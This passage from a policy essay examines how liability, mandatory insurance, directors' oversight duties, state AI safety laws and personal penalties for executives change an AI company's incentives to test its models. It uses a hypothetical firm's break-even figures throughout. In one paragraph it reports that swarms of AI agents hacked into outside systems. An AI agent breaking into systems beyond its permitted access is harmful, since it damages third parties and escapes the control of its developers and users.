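Liability, a legal duty to pay for the harm one causes, addresses the externality directly by making harm to outsiders a cost to the company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, observes that the company's prospectus covers catastrophes, rogue agents and lost jobs only as possible costs to Anthropic. The more of the harm a court would make Anthropic pay for, the closer the company's losses would be to the public's losses.

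A company cannot pay more in damages than it is worth. In the invented company, an accident would destroy half of the $100 billion market value and do $450 billion of harm to outsiders. If the company had to pay for all the harm, it would pay its remaining $50 billion, and the victims normally could not recover the other $400 billion from shareholders. The chief executive would lose all $500 million of her shares instead of half, so her break-even would fall from 6 points to 3, still five times the public's 0.6. The tests would cut the chance of an accident by 2 points, so she would still do better by skipping them.

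Earlier dividends make this worse. Suppose the company had paid out $20 billion the year before, of which the chief executive received $100 million. Only $30 billion would be left for the victims, and she would have $400 million of shares to lose. Her break-even would rise to 3.75 points. Creditors can sometimes recover a dividend if the company was already insolvent when it paid, but they can seldom recover one that a healthy company paid years before an accident. Debt has a similar effect, because lenders with a claim on particular assets usually get paid before victims do. A legal minimum of cash or capital would protect victims better than a dividend ban that begins after the accident.

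PG&E reached this limit. California courts make electricity companies pay for property that their lines burn, even if the companies were not careless, so PG&E faced strict liability before the Camp Fire. Its bankruptcy plan promised fire victims a trust worth $13.5 billion, about half of it in PG&E shares. This made people who had lost their homes to the company's fires some of its largest shareholders, and they needed its share price to rise. The trust has paid about 70% of the value of the claims it approved.

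It is also unclear when an AI company would have to pay at all. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that existing state negligence law could cover AI and that Congress should add strict liability for developers (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). Two proposed bills would make lawsuits easier, though neither would ensure that a company has enough money to pay damages. One, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people bring product liability claims under federal law when an AI system harms them (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*). The other, a draft from Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

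### What compulsory insurance could add

An insurer has money that the company lacks. Suppose the law makes the invented company buy $100 billion of cover for harm to outsiders, and the insurer judges the risk accurately. Each percentage point in the chance of an accident then adds $1 billion to the premium. If a safety measure cuts the chance by d, shareholders avoid an expected loss of $100 billion × d on their shares and save another $100 billion × d in premiums. A delay that costs them $3 billion pays if

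200d > 3,

so their break-even, and the chief executive's, is 1.5 points. The tests cut the risk by 2 points, and for the first time she gains by waiting for them.

| Rule | Break-even for the chief executive | Money available to victims |
|---|---|---|
| No liability to outsiders | 6 points | None |
| Full liability | 3 points | $50bn |
| Full liability, after a $20bn dividend | 3.75 points | $30bn |
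| Full liability and $100bn of insurance | 1.5 points | $150bn |
| Full liability and $400bn of insurance | 0.6 points | $450bn |

The last row matches the public's break-even point, but nobody sells that much cover. US nuclear operators must buy $500 million of insurance for each site and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. The insurance and the pool together provide about $16 billion.

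The example also assumes that the insurer knows whether the tests took place. If it cannot tell, the premium stays the same and the break-even returns to 3 points. Insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for accidents small enough for the policy to cover. Trout lists ways to prevent this, including inspections, premiums based on each company's conduct, and refusing to pay after gross negligence. Critics of his approach point to insurers that underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged policyholders to tick boxes and hide information.

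He proposes a narrow mandate that covers catastrophes, not routine claims. He would prefer a single specialist insurer that the big developers own together, so each would have a reason to check that the others were careful. He would also bar developers from using an insurer that they own alone, since that would leave the risk with the same shareholders. Pricing insurance for a catastrophe that has never happened would still be largely guesswork, but a company would have to show an outsider its test results to get even a rough premium.

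### The directors' duty to watch for danger

Shareholders can sometimes sue directors for failing to notice a danger. Under Delaware's *Caremark* decision of 1996, directors breach their duty of loyalty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring the company, or knowingly ignore serious warnings from that system. This is hard for shareholders to prove, and for years nearly all such cases failed.

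A food poisoning case made shareholder lawsuits against directors over safety more credible. In 2015, listeria in Blue Bell ice cream killed three people. Delaware's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that shareholders could sue the directors, who had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it, even though ice cream was all the company made.

Boeing's shareholders made a similar claim after the two 737 MAX crashes. In September 2021 a Delaware judge let the case continue, because the complaint described a board with no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no routine for hearing about it. The directors settled two months later for $237.5 million. Their insurers paid this money to Boeing, since the shareholders had sued on the company's behalf. The directors paid nothing themselves, and none of it went to the families of the 346 people who died. (Boeing separately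 provided $500 million for the families under its agreement with the Justice Department.)

The settlement also required Boeing to appoint a director with aviation safety experience and create an ombudsman for employees' concerns. These changes may do more for passengers than the money, but they came after the crashes. The easiest way for an AI company's board to protect itself against such a lawsuit is to have a safety committee that meets regularly and keeps minutes. Anthropic and OpenAI already have committees, so a shareholder would probably have to show that directors received a specific warning and deliberately did nothing. The leaked emails about OpenAI's executives dismissing safety warnings would matter in such a case only if the warnings had reached the board.

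Courts are more willing to hold directors liable for ignoring the law than for taking a bad business risk. A safety promise therefore becomes much more relevant to a *Caremark* claim once a statute requires the company to keep it.

### What three state laws make binding

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law's requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with a very large amount of computing power. These developers may change their frameworks, but must publish major changes and the reasons for them within 30 days. They may not make materially false statements about whether they are following their frameworks. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and may not retaliate against employees who report serious dangers.

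New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. These audits could do the most to make companies' promises verifiable, since regulators in the other two states depend mainly on what companies and whistleblowers tell them.

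The fines are small. California's are capped at $1 million per violation, and New York's at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

| Company | Revenue | Time it takes to earn $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest developer covered | $500m a year | About 18 hours |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07bn a year | 40 minutes |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8bn a quarter | 8 minutes |

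A $1 million fine would cost the invented company's chief executive about $5,000 through her shares, compared with the $15 million she would lose by delaying. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue for developers of general-purpose models. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, enough to influence a decision about a short delay.

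The state laws probably have more effect through the disclosures they require than through their fines. An incident report could set off lawsuits, alarm customers or lower the share price, and each can cost the company far more than the fine. A company that lies about its framework now breaks a specific law, whereas breaking the White House accord of September 2026 carries no penalty.

Congress could strengthen or remove these laws. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would require AI companies to show they were taking reasonable precautions (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). The draft would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined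 other groups in asking senators for binding federal standards that states could add to (ARI, 2026).

### Making executives personally liable

When a company pays a fine, its executives lose only their share of the fall in its value. Several proposals from 2026 would punish executives directly. On 1 October, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced a bill on hacking by AI agents, after swarms of OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems. The bill would let prosecutors charge developers who failed to install reasonable safeguards and who knew, or should have known, that their agents could hack. Murphy said executives might go to prison, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026).

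The bill responds to a gap in the main US hacking law, which requires prosecutors to prove that somebody knowingly gained access without permission. Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to break in. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer interviewed for *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), thinks lack of knowledge becomes a weaker defence with each incident, because companies now know what their agents can do. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybercrime unit, would not bring such a charge under the present law.

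*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further. It would ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development until a new agency had set rules, and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and the "corporate death penalty" for companies. Some employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but it has little chance in the present Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

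Giorgos Tsetis, who co-founded a hair-supplement company and now invests in Anthropic and xAI, wants consequences for leaders who knowingly release dangerous systems, underfund safety teams or hide problems. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (Tsetis, 2026), he recalls that personal responsibility for his products made him look for risks that were not on any checklist. Under US food and drug law, two egg producers, Jack DeCoster and his son Peter, each received three months in jail over a 2010 salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors had no proof that they knew their eggs were contaminated.

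Criminal cases against executives over safety failures are rare. PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over the Camp Fire and paid a fine of about $3.5 million, but no executive faced charges. After the 737 MAX crashes, prosecutors charged one Boeing employee, a technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

A personal penalty can be much smaller if it applies when tests are skipped rather than only after an accident. A $13.5 million penalty for skipping the tests would bring the hypothetical chief executive's break-even down to the public's 0.6 points, just as a bonus of that size for completing them would. If prosecutors caught only one offender in three, the penalty would have to be $40.5 million. A penalty that applied only after an accident would have to cost her another $2.25 billion, more than four times what she owns. Prison can deter people who could never pay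 such a sum, but a law against skipping required tests doesn't need to be nearly as severe. The law would have to forbid the company and its insurers from paying the penalty for her.

Penalties that are too harsh would make executives too cautious. If an accident cost the chief executive the equivalent of $5 billion, she would break even on a delay that cut the chance of an accident by 0.3 percentage points. She would then accept a delay that cut it by 0.4 points, even though this delay would cost the public $3 billion and avoid only $2 billion of expected harm. Patients might wait longer for drugs that a model could help to find. Several Republican senators at the hearing on rogue agents feared that new rules would let China take the lead. But executives are now prosecuted for safety failures so rarely that too much caution seems the smaller danger.

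Personal liability might also drive away good managers. The people most worried about an accident could be the first to refuse the job, leaving it to those who worry less. Higher pay could win back some of the more cautious candidates, at shareholders' expense. Staff might also stop putting warnings in writing if an email could later be used to convict their boss. Tsetis instead expects leaders who are personally liable to make sure problems reach them early. He is more likely to be right if the law gives credit for prompt reporting and punishes concealment more than mistakes.

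A company can also protect itself by promising less. Under SB 53, a vague framework is much harder to break than a precise one. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the California law in December 2025 and kept its older safety policy as a voluntary one. Two months later it removed the unilateral pause from the voluntary policy. It gave other reasons for that change, and nothing in the record connects it to the law. But keeping two documents lets a company leave its most demanding promises out of the one that a state can enforce. Legislators can reduce the incentive to be vague by setting a minimum, such as four weeks of outside testing before each major release. A developer would then have to meet that minimum even if it deleted the promise from its framework.
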